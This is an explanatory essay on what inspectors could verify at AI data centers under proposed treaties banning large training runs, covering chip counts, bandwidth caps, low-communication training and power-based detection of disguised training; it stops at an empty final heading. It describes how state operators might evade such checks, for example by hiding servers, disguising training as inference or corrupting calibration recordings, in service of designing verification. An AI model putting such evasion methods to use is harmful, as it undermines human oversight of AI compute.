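# Inspecting AI data centers: hardware only, or also workload records, configurations and firmware

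## What inspectors of an AI data center would have to establish

AI data centers house thousands of specialized chips on which companies and governments train and run AI systems. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would ban the largest training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that seven would send inspectors into data centers to check compliance. There is much less agreement on what the inspectors may examine. A host state could let them count chips and trace cables but keep every file closed, or it could also open the logs of past jobs, the machines' settings and the low-level software stored in them. The choice depends on what the data center contains, what exactly the rule is, and which facts would show that the operator has followed it.

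### What the building contains

The basic unit is the AI chip, a processor that does very many multiplications and additions in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). A server holds a few of them together with an ordinary processor, memory and network cards, and a rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds a stack of servers. *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, a technical guide from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, describes a typical rack, the GB200. It has 18 server trays with four GPUs each (72 in all), nine trays of switches that let the GPUs work as one unit, and eight shelves of power supplies. The processors in such a rack use over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. Racks in other data centers commonly use about 10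 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove 100 kilowatts of heat from so small a space, so the chips need liquid cooling, and the building needs large cooling equipment outside.

Several separate networks connect the racks. A fast compute network carries data between chips in different racks when they work on the same job. Another network links the servers to storage and to their users. A slower network connects to the management controllers, which are small computers built into the servers and switches. These let administrators control the equipment without going through its main system. NVIDIA keeps the management network physically separate from ordinary users.

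Software determines what this equipment does. People who use a cluster, a set of chips networked to work together, normally submit jobs to a job scheduler, a program that decides which chips run each job and when. NVIDIA's SuperPOD clusters use a scheduler called Slurm. A workload record is any stored account of what the chips did, and the most important one is the scheduler's list of jobs, with their chips, start times and durations. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), random placement on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower, so schedulers should keep the servers of a training job close together on the network.

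The cluster configuration is the settings that determine how chips are grouped, networked, power-limited and shared among users. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a chip, network card or server controller that governs how the device starts and behaves. NVIDIA's user guide for the GB200 has separate instructions for updating the firmware and for updating the operating system, so a server can have an ordinary operating system on top of altered firmware.

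### Training, inference and FLOP

A present-day AI model consists largely of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the parameters. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, for instance answers to users' questions. The same chips can do both, and both consist mostly of the same arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second.)

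Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training needs this forward pass too, and then a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. That makes 6. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses these two factors, with a further term for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Without that term, the size of a training run is approximately

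training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same amount of computation, the finished model could process about 7 trillion tokens for its users. Inspectors therefore couldn't tell from a total of 10²⁴ FLOP alone whether a data center had trained the model or run it for users.

Clusters never reach their theoretical peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak arithmetic that goes into the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives above 40% as the target for training, but real runs can fall well short of that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on recent NVIDIA chips, and 18% when slow restarts are included. Any estimate of what a cluster could have trained in a given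 time depends on the utilization assumed.

### The rule to be verified

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. No such agreement exists, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one is missing. The draft is still a good test case because it uses numbers to define the ban.

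Under the agreement, anyone may conduct a training run below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Above that, the state must report the run before it starts, with all code and data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. Training is illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for post-training. Post-training means further training of a model after its first large run, and includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. The agreement covers every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and all such clusters must be in declared facilities. One H100-equivalent is the speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip, 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A single GB200 rack far exceeds the 16 H100-equivalent threshold.

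MIRI's *Summary*, a short, informal account of the draft, repeats all four figures. They do not come from a precise calculation of danger. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version with the same definitions of FLOP, H100-equivalent and covered cluster, presents many of its numbers "only as guesses". Other proposals set much higher thresholds. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, four of the eight proposals state a threshold, and their outright bans begin at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP.

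The coalition's technical body may also grant exceptions for larger runs, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. At a site with such a permit, inspectors would need to know which model the chips were training as well as how much arithmetic they did.

Article VII of the draft deals with how to verify the use of chips. States accept continuous on-site verification, by methods that may include:

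- in-person inspectors
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips themselves, including remote deactivation
- declarations by the operator of the workloads the chips ran
- reruns of declared workloads, to confirm the declarations

The technical body chooses which methods on the list to use. Inspectors and cameras can work without access to anything stored on the machines, but declarations and reruns require some form of workload record. One government could therefore sign Article VII expecting inspectors to count racks, while another signs it expecting to read job logs. As a fallback, Article VII requires operators to power off chips whose use nobody can verify. It also permits less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. The other proposals do not settle the question either, since only three of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared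 include reruns of declared workloads.

### An inference center with 4,096 H100-equivalents

Suppose a state declares a data center with a capacity of 4,096 H100-equivalents, and the operator says it only runs inference with models that predate the agreement. The site would need 512 eight-chip servers if it used H100s, but only 23 racks if it used GB200s. NVIDIA rates one GB200 rack at 360 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second without skipping zeros, or about 182 H100-equivalents. Either way, the site is small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the world's deliveries by late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, about 3,700 times the site's capacity.

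At 40% utilization the arithmetic runs as follows:

4,096 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 620,000 seconds, or about seven days

The table sets this beside the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, for which Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization.

| Training FLOP | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s | 4,096 H100-equivalents at 40% | The same at 21% |
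|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Report and approval required above this | 7.3 days | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 10²³ | Post-training banned above this | 73 days | 17 hours | 33 hours |
| 10²⁴ | All training banned above this | 2 years | 7 days | 14 days |

The 40% utilization figure is a convention, and the true time could be half or twice as long. Lower utilization would lengthen it, while 8-bit arithmetic would shorten it, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second and the draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total. At 40% utilization in 8-bit, the center would pass 10²⁴ operations in under four days.

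The 10²³ limit matters most for this operator, because the models on site predate the agreement and any further training of them is post-training. The whole center would reach the limit in 17 hours. A tenth of the chips would reach it in a week, and the operator could go on serving customers with the rest.

Even a full run to 10²⁴ takes only about 2% of the center's year. The same 23 racks could spend the year on permitted inference or exceed the limit about fifty times, and an inventory of chips would be the same either way. Capacity shows only what a site could have done, so measuring it is useful only when the site could not have done what the rule forbids. Counting chips therefore settles very little under the MIRI draft, but it would nearly settle the matter under a 10²⁷ ceiling, because the center would need almost 20 years for one illegal run. Epoch AI makes the related observation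 that once a data center is finished, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computing power inside.

### Declared chips and undeclared chips

Inspectors have to find out whether the chips at the inference center do what the operator states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an analysis led from the research organization RAND, divides this into three requirements. First, the jobs on the operator's list must have run as described. Second, they must be of a permitted kind, since an operator might openly list a run that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices. Third, the list must be complete, since an operator could describe a thousand inference jobs accurately and leave out a single training run.

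No amount of access to a declared site can show whether the state owns other chips that it never declared, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate question. Inspectors at the inference center can confirm that the registered chips are still there, which makes it harder to move them somewhere secret. The MIRI draft helps by requiring a register of serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice of any transfer. But an unregistered cluster leaves no trace in the logs, settings or firmware of a registered one. For this reason, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for showing that a known cluster ran no undeclared work, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

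Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to conceal them. Smaller data centers lack the distinctive cooling towers and use equipment like that on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, a secret duplicate of the 4,096-chip center would draw only about 4 megawatts and could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in the same seven days.

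A violator could also combine the two kinds of cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers one who develops forbidden methods on a small hidden cluster, then carries out the large training run on monitored chips because they have the capacity for it. Good inspection of declared sites would catch the run, but finding the hidden cluster would depend on satellites, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and spies.

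### Kinds of access

At the declared site, negotiators can grant or refuse several kinds of access more or less independently.

| Access | What inspectors do | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | See, count, seal and film chips, racks, cabling and power systems | Number, type and location of chips; physical layout |
| Outside measurement | Attach meters and sensors to power, cooling and network lines | Power draw, heat and traffic over time; with some network taps, the data itself |
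| Workload records | Read the scheduler's job list and related logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips, when and for how long |
| Configurations | Read the settings of the cluster and its network | How chips are grouped, connected, power-limited and shared among users |
| Firmware | Check the low-level software on chips, network cards and controllers | Which versions are installed and how the devices start and behave |

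"Workload records" is the vaguest of these terms. A scheduler's job list may contain little beyond names, chips and times. Baker and colleagues envision declarations that would also include model weights (the trained parameters), data and training code, with technical protections to keep inspectors from copying them. Article VII of the MIRI draft mentions only declaring "workloads and operations" and does not specify the level of detail.

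Configurations and firmware also matter because of Article VII of the draft, which lets the technical body limit the speed of chips, the bandwidth between them or the numerical precision of their arithmetic, so that a cluster can still do inference but not large-scale training. An inspector can see a physical limit, such as a slow cable, but if the limit exists only as a setting or in firmware, the rack looks the same whether it is on or off.

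## What inspectors learn from hardware alone

Hardware-only access lets inspectors see, count, seal and film the equipment at a declared facility, but not read any data held on it. They can open a server to look at the chips inside or follow a cable from one rack to the next, but they can't log in to a machine or ask for its list of jobs. Meters on the power and network lines add a different kind of evidence.

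### Counts, seals, cameras and plans

An inspection starts from the operator's register. In the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, the register covers the type, quantity, location and serial numbers of the chips, and the links between them. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors check only a random sample of the registered chips.

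Sampling works better when more hardware is missing. Suppose the inference center with 4,096 H100-equivalents has 512 eight-chip servers, and the operator has secretly moved 51 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check 30 servers at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has moved only five servers, the chance is about 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 230 servers to raise it to 95%. Five servers hold 40 chips, well above the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities, so at a site of this size inspectors may as well count every server.

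A count is also accurate only if each box holds a working chip. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Justice Department alleges that three men sent servers with restricted chips to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. According to the indictment, the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed two people allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas. Fortune (2026) identifies the main defendant as a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

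The alleged trick involved boxed servers in storage. It would be harder in a working data center, where inspectors can open the servers and feel the heat coming off them. Still, a sticker is weak evidence of identity. Inspectors could also identify chips electronically, but that requires reading data from the device, which hardware-only access rules out.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An intact seal on a rack is evidence that nobody has opened the rack since the last inspection, and a camera can show people carrying out servers or laying new cables. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that such devices help detect tampering but do not prevent it, so a broken seal must have consequences. Seals are also difficult to use in data centers because technicians regularly replace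 failed parts. Unless an inspector attends each repair, broken seals will become routine and provide little evidence of tampering.

Inspectors can also check the building's rooms, electrical supply, cooling and cable ducts against the design drawings the operator submitted. If the inference center used 23 GB200 racks, its processors would need roughly 2.5 megawatts. A supply built for 10 megawatts would be a reason to look for more racks, and so would a duct leading to a hall that is not on the drawings. The comparison works best if the building contains little besides AI chips, since other computers also need power and cooling. The If Anyone Builds It draft therefore asks states to avoid housing the two together.

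Together these tools can establish how many chips a site has, where they are, how they are connected and whether anyone has moved them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes data center inspections as a way to assess a site's size and its compliance with hardware rules.

### The case for stopping at the hardware

A government could accept all of this and refuse anything further. It could argue that inspecting hardware needs little new technology and reveals few secrets. If a physical limit made the forbidden use impossible or hopelessly slow, inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips are doing.

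Existing technology is largely enough for counting chips. Scher and Thiergart judge that a chip registry could be running in less than a year and that physical inspections are technically feasible today, but that secure chips that report their own location are at least two years away. They also claim that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues give this some indirect support, since they expect that states could get around verification based on chip features, network taps or sensors until research on these methods progresses substantially.

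The substitution works well for finding out where chips are, because a person who can see a chip doesn't need the chip to report its position. It works less well for finding out what chips do, because someone standing beside a running server learns almost nothing about its software. To check how chips are used, Scher and Thiergart often envision temporary access to code, or rerunning declared work in a facility that both sides trust. Their claim may well be true, but much of it depends on access that a hardware-only agreement would exclude. They also warn that even the physical inspections would be politically difficult.

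Hardware-only inspection protects company secrets well, because model weights, training data and code all stay closed. Governments have more to worry about, because inspectors learn exactly where the chips are and how the site is laid out. If Anyone Builds It notes that Iran agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The draft's commentary counts this kind of vulnerability to attack as an advantage, since it makes breaking the agreement riskier, but a host state may disagree. Inspecting a data center inside a military base also exposes whatever else is on the base, and Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI chips there.

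Most of the argument depends on the physical limit. Without it, the inference center could exceed the MIRI draft's post-training threshold in 17 hours with every chip present and every seal intact.

### Switching chips off

The bluntest way to limit chips is to cut their power, which is the MIRI draft's fallback when nobody can verify how they are used. Inspectors, or another approved mechanism, must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

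Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off with hardware access alone, because a chip without power computes nothing, whatever software is installed on it. They could open the circuit breakers that feed the racks, seal them and point a camera at them, then do the same for batteries and generators. They would also have to keep counting the chips, because someone could carry them away and switch them on elsewhere. The If Anyone Builds It draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

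Verification has to be continual because an operator who broke the seals at the inference center could pass the post-training threshold within a day. Monthly visits would come too late. The If Anyone Builds It draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a live camera feed showed the seals being broken, inspectors already near the airport might just arrive in time, but they would still need someone with the power to stop the run.

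Destroying the chips would give much more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They propose keeping the chips because people benefit from running existing models on them.

The same consideration limits the power-off rule, which is reliable but deprives the host state of all use of the data center. The rule is probably most useful as a default that gives operators a reason to disclose more, because a company that refuses to show how it uses its chips has to keep them powered off. A state that wants to keep its secrets and still run an inference business needs a limit that prevents training but allows inference.

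### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose such a limit, based on how much data training and inference each have to move. A large training run usually splits its text among many groups of chips. Each group holds a copy of the model and uses its share of the text to calculate gradients, one number per parameter that indicates how the parameter should change. The groups average their gradients before the next step, so each group has to send and receive a set of numbers about as large as the model itself. A group doing inference receives only prompts and sends only answers.

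For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients (2 bytes each), one exchange over a link of 1 gigabit per second works out as follows:

70 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 140 GB

140 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes in each direction

Each group would spend far less time computing than waiting for gradients. A group of 128 H100s at 40% utilization would process 131,072 tokens, the amount per step in Scher and Thiergart's example, in about one second. It would then wait 19 minutes for the gradients.

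Text takes little bandwidth to send, since 17 bits are enough to identify one token from a vocabulary of 128,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate from published figures that 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, could read about 40,000 tokens per second. That is 85 kilobytes per second, or 0.07% of the gigabit link's capacity. A 70-billion-parameter model is faster and might need six times as much, which is still under 1%.

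Their own proposal is much stricter than a gigabit. They would put chips in groups of 128, with fast links of about 400 Gbit/s inside each group and only 1 Mbit/s between groups. They arrive at the second number in steps:

1. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B would move some 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. This is about 1.5 million times what inference needs.
2. A violator could compress the gradients perhaps a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often. The requirement falls to 13.1 MB per second, about 150 times what inference needs.
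3. To make even this run a hundred times slower, the link must carry no more than about 125 kilobytes per second, which is 1 Mbit/s.

A violator might instead divide the model by layers, so that each group holds some of the layers and passes on its intermediate results. These results are smaller than a full set of gradients but much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mbit/s link would let through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama's original training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

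Inspectors could check the cap by looking at the cables and switches, and use cameras to detect changes. At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group would take 75 days, so the design needs a physical switch that periodically opens a fast connection, for example every 48 hours. This equipment is not quite ready, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to take less than two years to develop. Groups could also exchange gradients while the fast connection is open, but all known training methods need exchanges far more often than every two days.

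The cap has other problems. A hidden radio transmitter as fast as a 5G phone would be enough to reconnect the groups, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Images and video might not fit through the link, which could force some sites to offer text only. An operator who decides to leave the agreement can plug the fast cables back in. Some training also consists mostly of inference, which the cap hardly slows. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well.

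For the MIRI draft, the size of the group is a more basic problem, because a cap between groups does not stop training inside one. The table shows how long an isolated group would take to reach the draft's limits, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

| Group | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | 8 | 1 year | 10 years |
| Scher and Thiergart's group | 128 | 23 days | 7.5 months |
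| One GB200 rack | 182 | 16 days | 5 months |
| Whole inference center, no cap | 4,096 | 17 hours | 7 days |

One group of 128 chips could therefore break the post-training limit in just over three weeks without sending gradients outside the group. The inference center has 32 such groups, and each could do this separately. The training text would be easy to bring in, because 2.4 trillion tokens come to about 5 terabytes, which would pass through a 400 Gbit/s connection in under two minutes while the switch was open.

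Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips to limit much larger training runs. A group that size would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap would be effective with that ceiling. Under the MIRI limits, groups would have to shrink to about eight chips. Eight H100s can hold a 70-billion-parameter model but not Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision, so the center could no longer run its largest models efficiently. With GB200 racks, whose 72 GPUs work as one unit, inspectors would also have to break up the connections inside the rack.

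### Training with less communication

The usual objection to bandwidth caps is that engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Many of these methods build on DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing how that copy's weights have changed.

By 2026, training over ordinary internet connections had reached a scale that matters for the MIRI draft. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took close to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft's limit for any training. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. With links of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, each 20 minutes of computing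 needed only 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model scored broadly on a par with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. That is an older standard, but the result still shows that a large training run can work over slow links.

This rules out a cap of 1 Gbit/s, because Lidin and colleagues trained over slower links. The 19 minutes in the example above assume that the operator trains in the ordinary way. A cap of 1 Mbit/s is over a hundred times tighter than their upload limit, and sending one of their compressed updates under it would take hours. Scher and Thiergart had also allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in communication, while 146-fold compression and an exchange every 30 steps give a reduction of about 4,400-fold. On this evidence the 1 Mbit/s cap remains viable, although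 the gap between the bandwidth that training and inference need is now much smaller than the original factor of 1.5 million.

Communicating less also makes the trained model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tests the basic method with eight groups over 100 Mbit/s links. When the groups synchronized every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 28.17. Better variants reduce this drop in quality, and a state that badly wanted the model might accept what remained.

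These methods will probably keep improving, because AI companies have ordinary reasons to want them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version in which no group waits for the others, so that a run can continue when chips fail. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing the run among 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. In real training runs at smaller scale, the models performed about as well as those from standard training. The If Anyone Builds It draft would restrict research on distributed training, partly to protect verification, but methods already published would remain available. Inspectors who rely on a cap would have to lower it as the methods improve, but they could not lower it below what honest operators need for text traffic.

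### Two identical halls

Suppose the inference center divides its chips between two halls of 2,048 H100-equivalents each, with the same racks, cabling and cooling. The chips in the first hall answer users' questions, while those in the second further train a model that predates the agreement. Without a cap, the second hall passes the post-training limit in about 34 hours. With Scher and Thiergart's cap, each of its 16 groups can train its own copy and pass the limit in 23 days.

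An inspector who walks through both halls finds the registered chips in their places, the seals intact and the cables as drawn. The footage shows technicians replacing the same kinds of parts in both. Both halls comply with any cap in the agreement. More inspectors or better cameras would not help, because the halls differ only in what the chips are computing. Powering off both would end the violation but also shut down the lawful service next door. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue that inspections in general could probably not detect unauthorized training unless the chips kept logs of their activity.

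## What power and network measurements add

The two halls look alike, but they draw electricity in different patterns and send different network traffic. Inspectors might be able to tell them apart by metering each hall's power supply, without logging in to any computers. A government that has agreed only to hardware access could reasonably object to the meter because it can reveal what the chips are doing, which the government wanted to keep private, even without reading any files. Article VII of the MIRI draft permits such measurements but does not specify whether they count as hardware access.

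### Analog sensors and network taps

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power, current and temperature. Network taps copy the digital traffic on a cable, which may include users' prompts, a model's answers or its parameters. Using sensors is therefore closer to inspecting equipment, while using taps is closer to reading data, but the difference is one of degree. Researchers have reconstructed the designs of AI models from the magnetic fields around a chip. Slow measurements of a whole building reveal much less than fast measurements of one processor.

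Chips already report their own power use and temperature. But software under the operator's control reads these values, so the operator could invent them or replay values from an earlier, permitted job, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Inspectors can instead use external sensors that they own and guard. They can also fit these sensors to chips that companies have already installed, which matters if an agreement has to cover those chips.

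### Recognizing training by its current

By 2020, researchers had begun using power draw to identify the programs running on supercomputers. The studies from 2020 to 2024 that Kimpson (2026) cites in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* all assume that the operator is not trying to hide anything. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered a cruder sign of training, the number of chips working on one job. They thought it unlikely to work between states, because a government could split a large job into several small ones that look harmless.

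Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether current alone could identify training. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings per second, while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier trained on labeled examples separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in those examples. Training stands out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the chip writes new parameter values in each step. Memory speed limits this operation, so the arithmetic units do less work and the current dips.

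Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a classifier that had learned from the others. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48–88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looks for the dip. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The method's weak point is disguises that the inspectors' classifier has not learned from, and a state with good engineers would look for one.

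### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's own experiment, from November 2026, uses a method that doesn't require inspectors to anticipate how prohibited work might be disguised. Inspectors first record the chip's current while it does permitted work. A detector trained on those recordings then flags anything that differs from them.

The test used one H200 GPU and a small language model with 168 million parameters. A coil around the supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. The permitted work was idling and two stages of inference, prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer). Other runs contained undisguised training, non-AI work, and training disguised in five ways, by mixing it with permitted work or altering its timing or power. The detector learned only from permitted work and judged the current in five-second windows. It flagged at least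 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five successive, overlapping windows look wrong. On a separate test day, 188 episodes of training were hidden in ordinary inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

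These are strong results for a method trained without any examples of cheating, but the experiment was much smaller than a large training run, which uses thousands of chips and far bigger models. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector. The detector scores each window by how unusual it looks, and the best-hidden training scored as low as 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629.

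An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. Non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. An agreement that relied on this method would have to require operators to declare everything they run and explain any undeclared work.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector uses recordings of permitted work as its reference, and Kimpson tested what happens when that reference is faulty. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the mistake is obvious. When idling was missing from the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip idled.

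If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the reference, the monitor can miss training later. The detector learns from one set of reference recordings, and a second set determines the threshold above which a window counts as unusual. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to a threshold set of about 28 minutes, which raised the threshold enough for the monitor to miss the best-hidden training entirely. When training made up 7% of the first set, the detector accepted a later run of full training as normal. In both cases, there were no extra alarms on permitted work to alert inspectors to the problem.

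Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This exposes the worst failures but not all of them. When the data used to set the threshold included the 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed disguised training.

Outside measurement therefore depends on knowing what ran on the chip during the calibration recording. This is the same problem as with the two halls, and cameras and seals do not solve it. Kimpson compares it to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors can match a warhead against a template but must first establish that the template is genuine. Someone the inspectors trust has to control the software on the chip while the probe records, which already goes beyond hardware-only access.

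Baker and colleagues suggest making the reference on the inspectors' own chips so that the operator cannot corrupt it. This would require signals to match across machines, and the evidence is discouraging. Kimpson trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, which also came from an H200, and tested them on the new recordings. One labeled all prefill as training, and the other missed one disguised run completely. Signals also vary from day to day. A reference made from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

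The inference center would probably need new recordings whenever it introduced a model or changed how it served one, so inspectors would need regular supervised access to the software if the company updated its models every few weeks. Kimpson did not test how this effort grows with the number of declared workloads.

### Eleven thousand alarms a day

One alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip. Suppose the inference center has 4,096 chips with a separate monitor on each:

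4,096 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 11,000 alarms a day

That is one every eight seconds. But a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, as the table shows. The middle rows assume that false alarms arrive at random.

| Basis for the rate | Alarms per chip per hour | Alarms per day on 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | 11,000 |
| Low end of the 95% range | 0.003 | 280 |
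| High end of the 95% range | 0.63 | 62,000 |
| Upper bound from inference alone | 6.3 | 620,000 |

The last row matters because the only alarm came while the chip was idle. The test day included only 28 minutes of declared inference, which this center would run most of the time. No alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out several alarms an hour.

Inspectors could add up the time that all the chips spend in alarm instead of investigating each alarm. At 40% utilization, passing the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, so a few seconds of alarm on one chip are harmless. Kimpson's data from idle chips are consistent with false alarms up to 0.1% of the time, or about 98 chip-hours a day across the center. An operator who kept hidden training within that amount would need almost two years to reach the limit. This is encouraging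 if the false-alarm rate is as low on busy chips.

Sustained alarms on hundreds of chips are harder to resolve. They could mean a prohibited training run, but also a software update, a new model or a weather simulation. Without workload records, inspectors could apply a classifier that looks specifically for training, interview the staff, or ask the operator to repeat the work under observation, though repeating it only helps if they can establish that the same work ran the first time. They could also order the chips off until the operator explains, but this would disrupt a lot of legitimate work if most alarms are false. The obvious request is for the job scheduler's entry for those chips and hours, which is far less than the whole log but is still a workload record.

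### One meter for many chips

Fitting a probe to every chip is also a lot of work. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per rack might be enough if states accept larger errors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange gradients in step, about once a second. The facility's power rises and falls with this cycle, while the many separate requests in inference produce no steady rhythm. A program that tracks the rhythm as it drifts detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms on 1% of samples without a main training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

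The simulated operator tried eight disguises. Only one worked well, and it depended on very irregular training steps. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of measurements still exposed 87% of such runs. In a small real training run, the irregular steps also required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model.

No one has yet tested this on a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from published work, but they built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measurements. Some lawful work also draws power in a regular rhythm, including large batches of inference and the small-scale training that the MIRI draft permits. A battery between the meter and the chips could flatten the signal. Operators may install one for an innocent reason, because these power swings cause problems for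 the electricity grid. Inspectors would then have to put the meter between the battery and the chips, which could mean inside the racks.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

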